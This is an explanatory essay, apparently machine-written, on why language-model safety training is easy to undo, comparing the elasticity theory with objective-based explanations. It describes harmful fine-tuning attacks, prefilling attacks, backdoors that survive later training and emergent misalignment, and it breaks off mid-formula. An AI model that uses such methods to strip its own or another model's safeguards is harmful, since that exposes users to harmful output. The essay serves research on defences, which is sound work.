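# Does the amount of training or the training objective determine how deeply a language model's behavior is embedded?

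## What is being asked, and why it is hard to test

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. These probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training the model in stages. Some of the later training is safety training, which makes a chatbot decline requests such as explaining how to break into a house. Safety training has proved easy to undo, and researchers disagree about why.

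A common explanation for why safety training is easy to reverse is that it is very small compared with the training that came before it. There are two rival explanations. The first is that the training objective, meaning the loss or reward that training optimizes, determines where a model changes at all. The second is that the behavior itself determines how large a change the model needs, and a behavior that needs only a small change is easy to reverse however much training produced it.

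### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. For a text of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, training minimizes the loss −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives each actual token a high probability. Many developers then add midtraining, which applies the same kind of training to selected documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models with openly published training data, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining weighted toward math, code and question answering.

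A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the responses in example conversations, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

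Safety post-training is part of these later stages rather than a separate stage. It consists of the examples or rewards that concern harmful requests and the values the model is meant to have.

### The compute-share explanation

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how quickly fine-tuning can undo safety post-training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model produced harmful output for 1.5% of test requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At 64 examples per step, six steps is fewer than four passes through the 100 examples. Other fine-tuning attacks have needed only ten examples, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

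The training stages also differ greatly in size. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters (weights) that was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning used 60.59 billion tokens, less than 1% as many. Only about 0.08 billion of those were safety data, or roughly one token for every 100,000 tokens of pretraining. The true proportion of safety training is somewhat higher because later reinforcement learning also rewarded safety, among other things, but how much higher depends on how one counts.

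One could infer from numbers like these that safety training is fragile because there is so little of it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suggest more cautiously in *Alignment Pretraining* that tendencies a model acquires early may be difficult to overwrite, since pretraining typically accounts for most of its compute and data. They cite elasticity, the reported tendency of a fine-tuned model to return toward its pretraining distribution when trained further.

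The explanation is a causal claim that a behavior would have lasted longer if it had received more training and nothing else had changed. The size comparison shows that safety training is small and fragile, but not that it is fragile because it is small. Backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, are a difficult case for the simple version of the explanation. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites, next to the ten-example attacks, experiments in which deliberately implanted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. The experimenters had trained these backdoors in after pretraining, with a comparably tiny share of the data. One possible reply is that later training rarely involved the trigger. That seems fair, but it implies that a small share is not enough by itself to make a behavior fragile.

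If the amount of training determines how deeply behavior is embedded, developers can make safe behavior more durable by enlarging safety training or moving it into pretraining. Otherwise, they may spend a lot on these changes with little benefit.

### What "more training" could mean

"More training" can be measured in at least four ways. The simplest is the number of tokens that taught the behavior. Another is the number of gradient steps, which depends on how many tokens developers put into each step. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 million tokens per step in pretraining. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to a closely related model, with about 1 million tokens per step in fine-tuning. At those settings, the same number of tokens produces about four times as many steps in fine-tuning as in pretraining. The steps also differ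 in size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) lists a peak learning rate, which scales the size of each step, of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the first stage of fine-tuning, about seventeen times lower.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation C = 6NT operations for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning takes roughly 10N operations per token instead of 6N, because the model must first generate the response and a reference copy must evaluate it, and each of these forward passes adds about 2N. Compute can also rise without giving the model anything more to learn from. One midtraining stage in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used more compute than the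 stage it replaced because of padding, which is filler that brings documents up to a fixed length.

The fourth measure is volume share, the behavior's volume as a fraction of all the model's training. It also depends on how much other training the developer did.

The measures can disagree. In an invented example, two models have 1 billion parameters each, but the first is trained on 4 trillion tokens in total and the second on 1 trillion. The first learns behavior A by supervised fine-tuning, in steps of 1 million tokens, and the second learns behavior B by reinforcement learning, in steps of 100,000 tokens.

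| Measure | Behavior A | Behavior B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 million | 30 million | A |
| Gradient steps | 40 | 300 | B |
| Compute (operations) | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | B |
| Share of all tokens | 0.001% | 0.003% | B |

People who think more training makes a behavior last need to say which row they mean before they can predict whether A or B will survive longer.

The disagreement also arises in real cases. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 GPU-days. Its reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or over 290,000 GPU-days, so it used about twice as much GPU time as pretraining. (GPU time is an imperfect measure of arithmetic because generating responses tends to use the hardware less efficiently.) A year earlier, an extended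 reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model used 224 GPUs for 21 days, only around a ninth of the GPU time of its main pretraining run.

Pretraining no longer takes up most of the compute in every model's training, at least when measured in GPU time. The assumption that safety training takes little compute seems better supported. Beam's large reinforcement learning campaign was mainly for coding, reasoning and agent tasks, and safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning data even for the specialist model that Reflection AI trained for alignment and safety.

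### What "deeply embedded" could mean

Depth is no less ambiguous than volume. Researchers use the word for the results of at least four tests.

Token depth is how far into a response the trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's. To measure it, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the two models' predictions for each token of an answer, given the tokens before it. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Safety training mainly changed the predictions for the first few tokens.

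Retention is how much of a behavior remains after later fine-tuning on something else. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests this by midtraining a model on safety material, then putting it through supervised fine-tuning on a mix of 10,000 records, one version of which contains no safety examples. Retention is distinct from how strong the behavior was when its own training ended, so two models can look equally safe on release but differ in how long they stay safe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured both and found that as the proportion of safety samples in fine-tuning rose, retention improved faster than immediate safety did.

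Persistence through reinforcement learning needs its own test because reinforcement learning and fine-tuning train the model on different text. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward text that someone else supplied. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so it directly rewards or penalizes only behaviors that appear in them, and it repeatedly discourages those that lower the score.

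Generalization is whether the behavior appears in situations unlike those in training. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI system must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They generated training documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503. Adding documents about misaligned AIs to pretraining raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first group but left it at 40% on the held-back questions. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 45% to 9% on the first group and from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions.

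A behavior can pass one of these tests and fail another. Before the attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals were broad, covering nearly everything in a benchmark of eleven kinds of harm, but six gradient steps removed most of them. The implanted backdoors lasted through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but by design they do not generalize beyond the trigger.

Token depth does not guarantee retention either. A model might have learned to break off a harmful answer at the two-hundredth token through a weight change that is quick to reverse. Measured retention also depends on the fine-tuning used to test it. A refusal that survives a thousand steps of fine-tuning on arithmetic may not survive six on harmful answers, so a retention figure means little without the data, the learning rate and the number of steps.

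### Why pretraining's durability proves little

What models learn in pretraining seems to last, while what they learn in safety post-training does not. This is the most obvious evidence for the compute-share explanation, but it is hard to interpret because the two stages differ in much more than the amount of training.

Pretraining and the later stages of training differ in content and, to varying degrees, in objective. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pretraining's loss and usually applies it only to the response, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning optimize something else. Pretraining text covers nearly every subject, while safety data consist largely of harmful requests and suitable replies.

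The gap in diversity can be wider than the token counts suggest. NVIDIA's safety set for Nemotron 3 Ultra holds about 135,000 examples, of which about 45,000 are in English and the other 90,000 are machine translations of those into six languages. Translation tripled the number of examples without tripling the number of situations they cover. The behavior that safety training produces can also be uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize".

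Timing also makes the question hard to test. Pretraining starts from random weights, and all later training builds on the result. Safety post-training comes near the end, when the model already has most of its abilities and the learning rate is usually low. In a finished model, observers can find only the pretrained behavior that post-training did not erase, so some of pretraining's apparent durability may be survivorship bias.

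The two training stages differ in volume, objective, content, diversity and timing. Any difference in how deeply they embed behavior therefore has at least five possible causes, and repeating the comparison on a larger model or with a better benchmark would not separate them.

### What an experiment must hold fixed

To test the effect of the amount of training, an experimenter would give copies of one model different amounts of the same kind of training, with the same objective and learning rate, at the same point in the training process. The experimenter would then give all the copies identical later training and use the same test to measure how deeply the behavior is embedded in each.

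Each way of increasing the amount of training also changes something else. Adding new examples makes the data more diverse. Repeating existing examples keeps diversity constant, but the model may start to memorize them. Increasing the share of safety data in a mix of fixed size means removing other data, while adding safety data on top of the mix makes the whole run longer. Since no single design avoids all these problems, a result that holds under several designs is stronger evidence than a large effect under one.

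The effect of content is easier to isolate. Tice and colleagues trained one model with synthetic documents about aligned AIs and another with synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, then gave both the same post-training. Each set of documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Because the amount of training, the objective and the timing were the same for both models, a difference between them is hard to attribute to the amount of training. For the same reason, the comparison can't show what effect a different amount would have had.

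The effect of the objective is hard to isolate because it is difficult to find a common unit for the amount of training under different objectives. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts the compute used for reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of midtraining tokens, then varies how a fixed budget is split between the two methods while keeping the data distribution the same. The paper studies reasoning, but its method would also apply to safety. However, the method equalizes only compute. Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer tokens, and the number of gradient steps can also differ.

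Experimenters also need to account for how often each model showed the behavior before fine-tuning. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another 70%, and after identical fine-tuning they refuse 60% and 50%. The first still refuses more often, but its refusal rate fell by 39 percentage points, compared with 20 for the second. Which model's behavior lasted better depends on whether one measures the final rate or the drop. Models that received different amounts of training will often start at different rates, so an experimenter should either match them at the start or report both figures.

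Finally, any comparison has to use the same behavior throughout. The smallest change that makes a given model refuse to help a burglar may differ from the smallest change that teaches it that Paris is the capital of France. If refusal needs only a small change and a body of factual knowledge needs a large one, the knowledge could outlast the refusal even if both had received the same amount of training.

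## The case that volume determines depth

The theory of elasticity is the most developed version of the compute-share explanation. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained on several datasets keeps its fit to the larger ones at the expense of the smaller ones. Pretraining data far outweighs alignment data (examples of safe, helpful or otherwise intended behavior), so on this view further fine-tuning tends to return the model to its pretraining distribution. They compare this to a planner who maximizes a region's economic output by sending resources to its one big city before its villages.

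Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution when developers try to align it. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to revert quickly when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues hold that rebound is faster the more alignment training a model has had.

Ji and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in 2024 and published the full paper in July 2025. Later papers cite it to explain why safety training is fragile. *Beyond Safe Data*, for instance, lists several experimental signs that safety post-training is shallow and gives elasticity as the theoretical explanation.

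### Training as compression

The theory starts from an equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to encode text, and it uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The total is the pretraining loss in different units, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the encoded text. Ji and colleagues define the compression rate γ as the encoded length divided by the original length, so a lower γ means the model fits the data better.

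The proof relies on replacing the neural network with an idealized compressor. Each response is written as a string of 0s and 1s, and the strings form a tree that forks at each digit. Each branch is labeled with the share of responses that continue that way. A model of limited size can represent only the top d layers of the tree, where d is greater for larger models. Within those layers, the compressor gives common responses short codes and rare responses long ones.

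Dataset size enters when the compressor has to handle several datasets at once. The combined tree gives each branch an average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by their sizes:

p = Σ |Dᵢ| pᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|

Suppose that 90% of alignment responses and 0.1% of pretraining texts take the refusal branch, and that there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data. The combined tree gives that branch a probability of about 0.19%. The alignment data nearly double the probability, but it is still very close to the pretraining value.

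Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so Ji and colleagues compare them by a normalized compression rate:

γ(Dᵢ/D) = log M − γ(Dᵢ)

Here M is the number of endpoints in the truncated tree for dataset Dᵢ, and D is all the data together. If every endpoint were equally likely, encoding one would take log M, so the normalized rate is roughly how much the compressor saves compared with knowing nothing about the dataset. By this formula a higher value means a better fit, but Ji and colleagues describe smaller values as better and interpret their main result on that basis.

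### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for a disturbance, such as later fine-tuning. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. As the disturbance grows, the normalized rates satisfy

dγ(D₂/D)/dl = Θ(k · dγ(D₁/D)/dl)

and both derivatives are positive. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues take this to mean that the disturbance worsens the fit to both datasets, but worsens the fit to the alignment data about k times as fast. With 3 trillion pretraining tokens and 3 billion alignment tokens, k is 1,000, so a small disturbance would degrade the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

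The name comes from an analogy with two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, so the softer spring stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's corresponds to stretch. The product of dataset size and this change is the same for every dataset.

The proof assumes that the ratio k is very large, that l is very small, and that the three datasets have unrelated distributions. It also assumes that the probabilities of the tree's endpoints follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset, so that a few endpoints are much more probable than the rest, and that the compressor fits all three datasets together.

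Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work. The assumption also affects the example above. Their proof gives a ratio of roughly k/α², where α is a parameter of the Pareto distribution, and they assume α is large. If α were 10, the thousandfold difference would shrink to about tenfold.

A shorter argument gets the factor of k without any Pareto distribution. When a model fits two datasets jointly as well as it can, their pulls on the weights cancel out:

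|D₁| ∇L₁ + |D₂| ∇L₂ = 0

L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the pretraining data and the alignment data, and the gradients ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ describe how those losses respond to changes in the weights. It follows that ∇L₂ = −k∇L₁. Any small change to the model therefore alters the loss on the alignment data k times as much as the loss on the pretraining data. In the example, k is 1,000.

The minus sign corrects the published theorem. A disturbance that worsens the fit to the alignment data slightly improves the fit to the pretraining data. The published proof has both fits moving in the same direction because it neglects a term slightly larger than the difference it derives. The correction arguably helps the theory, because it means that a model that loses its alignment does move back toward pretraining.

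However, the sizes of the datasets determine only the ratio. Whether a disturbance worsens the fit to the alignment data depends on what the disturbance contains. Harmful answers to the same requests would worsen it, but unrelated text might not. Under the theorem's independence assumption, unrelated text would slightly improve the fit, because it makes an average dominated by pretraining a little more even.

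### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on one of three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer wrongly) or BeaverTails (conversations about safety). They split each dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after training on each part. Each checkpoint then answered a set of held-out prompts. The researchers trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, which they call inverse alignment.

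The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, training from the third checkpoint back to the first gave a loss of 0.1666, against 0.2346 from the first to the third. The largest gap was between 0.2268 and 0.3229, for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca. Many of the other gaps were small, especially on the safety data, where six of the nine were under 0.01. The smallest was between 0.1719 and 0.1721, on TruthfulQA.

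The same direction would be unlikely to appear 27 times by chance, although the comparisons overlap and Ji and colleagues give only one figure for each, without repeated runs. The result may not reflect a pull toward pretraining, because training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, learning from them would produce a lower loss even without that pull. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so it cannot show that pretraining volume caused the difference.

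The rebound experiments used Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the examples were favorable and unfavorable IMDb movie reviews, and a classifier measured how often the model's own reviews were favorable. In the other, they were safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and a separate model scored the fine-tuned model's own answers for safety.

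Copies trained on more positive examples performed better at first. Once the negative training began, their performance fell faster and ended up below that of copies trained on fewer. After the initial drop, the decline slowed and leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound, which occurs while the model is far from its pretraining distribution, and the slow phase to resistance, which occurs once it is close.

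They also found that rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterward, and a 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded. Rebound still occurred on the movie reviews when they used DPO for the negative training, with the unfavorable review as the preferred response. It also occurred when they trained on negative examples first, so it isn't specific to good behavior.

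Only one of these experiments varied the volume of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared released checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and found that those with more pretraining rebounded faster. On the movie reviews, the same was true of checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens.

This is Ji and colleagues' best direct evidence for the volume view. Still, later checkpoints are also more capable, and may therefore pick up any new behavior faster, including the negative one. The results for model size fit this explanation, since larger models rebounded faster even though parameter count doesn't appear in the theorem's ratio. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and that they don't know how much training data is needed for elasticity to appear.

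### What later work has confirmed and disputed

Later experiments mostly support the observation that fine-tuned models quickly revert toward their pretrained behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a base Qwen model with its standard aligned version and a version that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The aligned version gave a harmful response a low probability, while the base and misaligned versions gave it much higher probabilities that were similar to each other. This fits the idea that the narrow fine-tuning had partly removed the alignment rather than taught the model something new.

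Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that aligned models drifted toward the pretraining distribution even when fine-tuned on harmless data. They fine-tuned the models on 3,000 examples, chosen in different ways from about 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the weights most, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 2.1% to 18.4%. Using random examples instead raised it to 12.7%, and using examples with medium-sized gradients raised it to 5.8%.

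The copy trained on large-gradient examples was also the closest to the pretrained model, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the medium-gradient copy. Bach and colleagues consider this consistent with elasticity. But all the copies had the same pretraining, alignment training and number of new examples, so volume can't explain why some drifted more than others. Many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the aligned model's wordy style.

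In the most direct follow-up, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, then on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their original level of safety, no matter how many steps of safety training they had received. Models trained to give harmful advice reverted just as readily after a few steps of training on good advice.

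Huang and colleagues explain rebound without mentioning the size of the pretraining data. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the training example and lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have produced. If a model nearly always refuses, and nearly always in the same words, the second effect falls heavily on those words. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound term is

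−π⁺ Σ(qᵢ⁺)² + π⁻ Σ(qᵢ⁻)²

where π⁺ is the probability that the model will give a safe response, π⁻ is the probability that it will not, and qᵢ⁺ and qᵢ⁻ are the probabilities of each possible next token within safe and unsafe responses. A negative value pushes the model away from safety. Take a model that is safe 95% of the time and whose unsafe responses have ten equally likely first tokens. If its safe responses always begin with the same token, the term is about −0.95. If they too have ten equally likely first tokens, it is −0.09.

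As this predicts, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster. They couldn't measure the two forces directly in a large model, and their theory covers short fine-tuning runs rather than pretraining. But the theory does show that a model can rebound without a pull that grows with the size of its pretraining data.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers another explanation that does not rely on data share. Fine-tuning on a harmless task may not change the weights in safety-relevant directions at first, but the curvature of the loss gradually bends training toward those directions. Under the paper's conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the length of fine-tuning would multiply the damage by sixteen.

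The evidence that safety training is quick to reverse is much stronger than the evidence that the large amount of pretraining is the reason.

### Fitting datasets together and training on them in turn

The theorem describes a model that fits all of its datasets at once. In practice, developers train on the datasets in sequence, and by the time they fine-tune a model on safety examples, they no longer train on most of the pretraining text. Pretraining can then influence the model only through the weights it produced.

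A model with a single weight, w, shows how much this matters. Suppose the loss is ½(w − y)², where y is the target, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each step then closes 1% of the gap between w and y. The target is 0 during pretraining and 1 during alignment.

Pretraining brings w to 0 and keeps it there. If w starts at 5, it falls to about 0.0002 after 1,000 steps. Then 300 steps of alignment raise w to about 0.95, and 100 steps of fine-tuning back toward 0 reduce it to about 0.35, whether pretraining lasted a thousand steps or a billion.

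Fitting both datasets jointly gives a different answer, because the best value of w then depends on each dataset's share of the examples. With a million pretraining examples at 0 and 300 alignment examples at 1, the best w is the average over all the examples, about 0.0003. With ten times as much pretraining data, it would be about 0.00003.

The joint fit also describes aligned models poorly. A model with w = 0.0003 has hardly learned the behavior, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat refused nearly all harmful requests before anyone attacked it. A real model can tell a harmful request from ordinary web text and so can fit both datasets well, as a defender of elasticity could reply. But in that case the datasets hardly conflict. If the model fits both perfectly, ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ are both zero, so the factor of k has no effect.

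The one-weight model can also show what happens with different amounts of alignment training:

| Steps toward 1 | w after alignment | w after 100 steps back toward 0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

More alignment training helps until w gets close to its target, and after that it adds almost nothing. How much of the alignment then survives depends on the number of later training steps and their learning rate.

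### Whether long pretraining can leave a trace

The best reply for the volume view is that real networks have billions of weights, not one. Many different settings of those weights fit the pretraining text about equally well, and longer training can move a model from one region of settings to another. Two models that behave alike could then respond differently to the same fine-tuning because one was pretrained for longer.

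A model with two weights shows that this is possible. Suppose its output is the product a × b, and it is trained with the same squared loss as before. The output is 0 whether a = 1 and b = 0 or a = 3 and b = 0. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², so the second model initially moves nine times as fast toward any new target. If longer pretraining tended to increase a, models with more pretraining would both learn and lose later behavior faster. TinyLlama's checkpoints could have rebounded faster with more pretraining for a similar reason, without any force pulling them back to the pretraining distribution.

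There is some evidence of such traces. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial setting in which the experimenters controlled all the pretraining data. They pretrained four models for 15,000 steps, varying the share of the data that showed an undesired variant of the behavior from 32.5% to 100%. They then gave all four the same 3,000 steps of alignment training toward the other variant. When they later fine-tuned the models toward the undesired variant on a narrow task, the change spread further in the models pretrained on more of that variant. The ratio of the change elsewhere to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37.

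The composition of pretraining can still matter after identical later training, which the one-weight model would not predict. But the result is about how widely misalignment generalizes, not how fast the aligned behavior disappears. The total length of pretraining was also fixed, so raising the share of one variant lowered the share of everything else, and the model at 100% had never seen the desired variant before alignment. The paper leaves open whether the pattern holds in natural language.

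Huang and colleagues found that longer safety training left a larger effect on a model even after the training was reversed. They compared Gemma-2-2B models that had undergone safety training and then its reversal, each at the point where it was about as safe as the original. In one run, the original model gave the safe training answers an average log-probability of −1.376 per token. After the reversal, the average was −1.152 for a model that had received 128 steps of safety training and −1.041 for one that had received 1,024 steps. Two other runs showed the same pattern, and models with longer initial safety training also relearned the safe behavior faster.

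Here the amount of training clearly had a lasting effect on the weights. The result is mixed for the volume view, because this effect made the behavior easier to restore but did not preserve it. The same was true of bad behavior, so a model that developers have trained to stop giving harmful advice may return to it quickly.

Other traces of training seem to depend on more than its amount. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that how much refusal a model later loses can depend on which text it saw in the final stretch of pretraining, even when that stretch was equally long. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the advantage of including alignment data from the first token rather than in midtraining grew with the pretraining budget on harder tests, but not on tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

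### The trouble with adding more safety data

The rebound experiments are some evidence against the idea that developers can make safe behavior last by adding more safety training. Models trained on 10,000 positive alignment examples fell faster and ended up lower than models trained on 1,000.

The theorem doesn't predict this. It compares how fast one model loses its fit to two datasets, whereas the experiments compare models with different amounts of alignment data. In a joint fit, 1,000 harmful examples shift the overall average by roughly their share of all the data. That share is almost the same whether the alignment set has 1,000 examples or 10,000, because nearly all the data comes from pretraining.

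A model that has moved further from its starting point can be expected to fall faster, since it has further to go back. In the table above, w drops by 0.60 when alignment lasted 300 steps and by 0.40 when it lasted 100, but the value that started higher also stays higher, at 0.35 against 0.23. Neither the theorem nor the one-weight model can explain why the models of Ji and colleagues crossed over. One possibility is that more training on similar examples made the models' responses more uniform, which strengthens rebound in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

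It is also unclear how general the crossing is. Huang and colleagues saw a rapid return to the starting level after both short and long safety training. They varied the number of gradient steps, whereas Ji and colleagues varied the number of examples.

Defenders of the volume view can reply that 10,000 examples is still tiny compared with pretraining. At 300 tokens each, they would total 3 million tokens, so with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, k would still be a million. On this view, developers would have to change pretraining itself. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, although they consider it expensive, and others have tried adding alignment data during pretraining. This reply can explain why 10,000 examples would help no more than 1,000, but not why they would do worse.

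## The case that the objective determines depth

According to the elasticity theory, safety training is fragile because it makes up a small share of the training data. A rival explanation is based on which parts of a response the training changes. If an objective affects only the first few tokens, training ten times as long with it will change those tokens further and hardly change the rest. Most of the evidence for this view is about token depth, whereas elasticity is a theory of retention.

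### Why a few tokens are enough for a refusal

Qi and colleagues found that most of the effect of safety training is in the first few tokens of a response. Those tokens matter so much because even a base model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful output for 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its responses with "I cannot" lowered the rate to 16.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The longer opening cut the Gemma-7B base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than how responses begin.

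A harmful opening has the opposite effect. When the experimenters started Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, it gave harmful output 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training can therefore make a 300-token harmful answer a million times less likely by making only its first token a million times less likely. The other 299 tokens can keep the probabilities they had in the base model, so if someone prefills the first token, the trained model can be as likely as the base model to complete the answer.

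Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary training seldom affects more than the opening of a response. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write example responses don't start giving harmful instructions and then stop. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's own responses begin with a refusal, the reward has almost no harmful openings left to penalize.

### Training on recovery

As a first remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples of recovery. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to produce the refusal. Half the time the refusal came directly after the request, and otherwise it came after the opening tokens of the harmful answer, with the number of tokens drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Each batch also included four ordinary instructions for every safety example, to preserve the model's other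 abilities. Training took about 160 gradient steps.

Afterwards, prefilling five tokens produced harmful output 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and prefilling 40 tokens did so 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Attackers who tried many sampling settings and kept the worst output succeeded 11.3% of the time, down from 54.9%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model rose at later positions. Qi and colleagues point out that this measure can't show whether a change makes the model safer, so the attack results matter more.

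This comparison did not match the amount of training, because the original model received none of the 160 extra steps. A better-controlled comparison comes from varying the length of the longest harmful opening used in training:

| Longest harmful opening in training | Harmful output after 5 prefilled tokens | After 20 | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
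| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

The last four rows used the same requests and recipe, so extra safety training can't explain why the harmful rate at 40 tokens was 41.8% in one row and 4.5% in another.

The table has no row for a model that received the extra training with plain refusals only. Lyu, Cai and colleagues ran that control in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in two ways, placing the refusal either directly after the request or after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When they prefilled 25 harmful tokens, the model trained on plain refusals produced harmful output 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on delayed refusals. With 100 prefilled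 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%.

Every model in both experiments trained with the ordinary next-token loss, and the experiments varied the text before the refusal. The effects are therefore large but not strictly effects of the objective. They support the slightly different claim that token depth depends on which positions the training signal reaches, which a developer can change through the loss or the examples.

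### Protecting the first tokens

The second remedy does change the loss. Qi and colleagues applied it to later fine-tuning, where they wanted a model to learn a new task without losing its refusals. For each token they replaced the usual loss with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(π/π₀))

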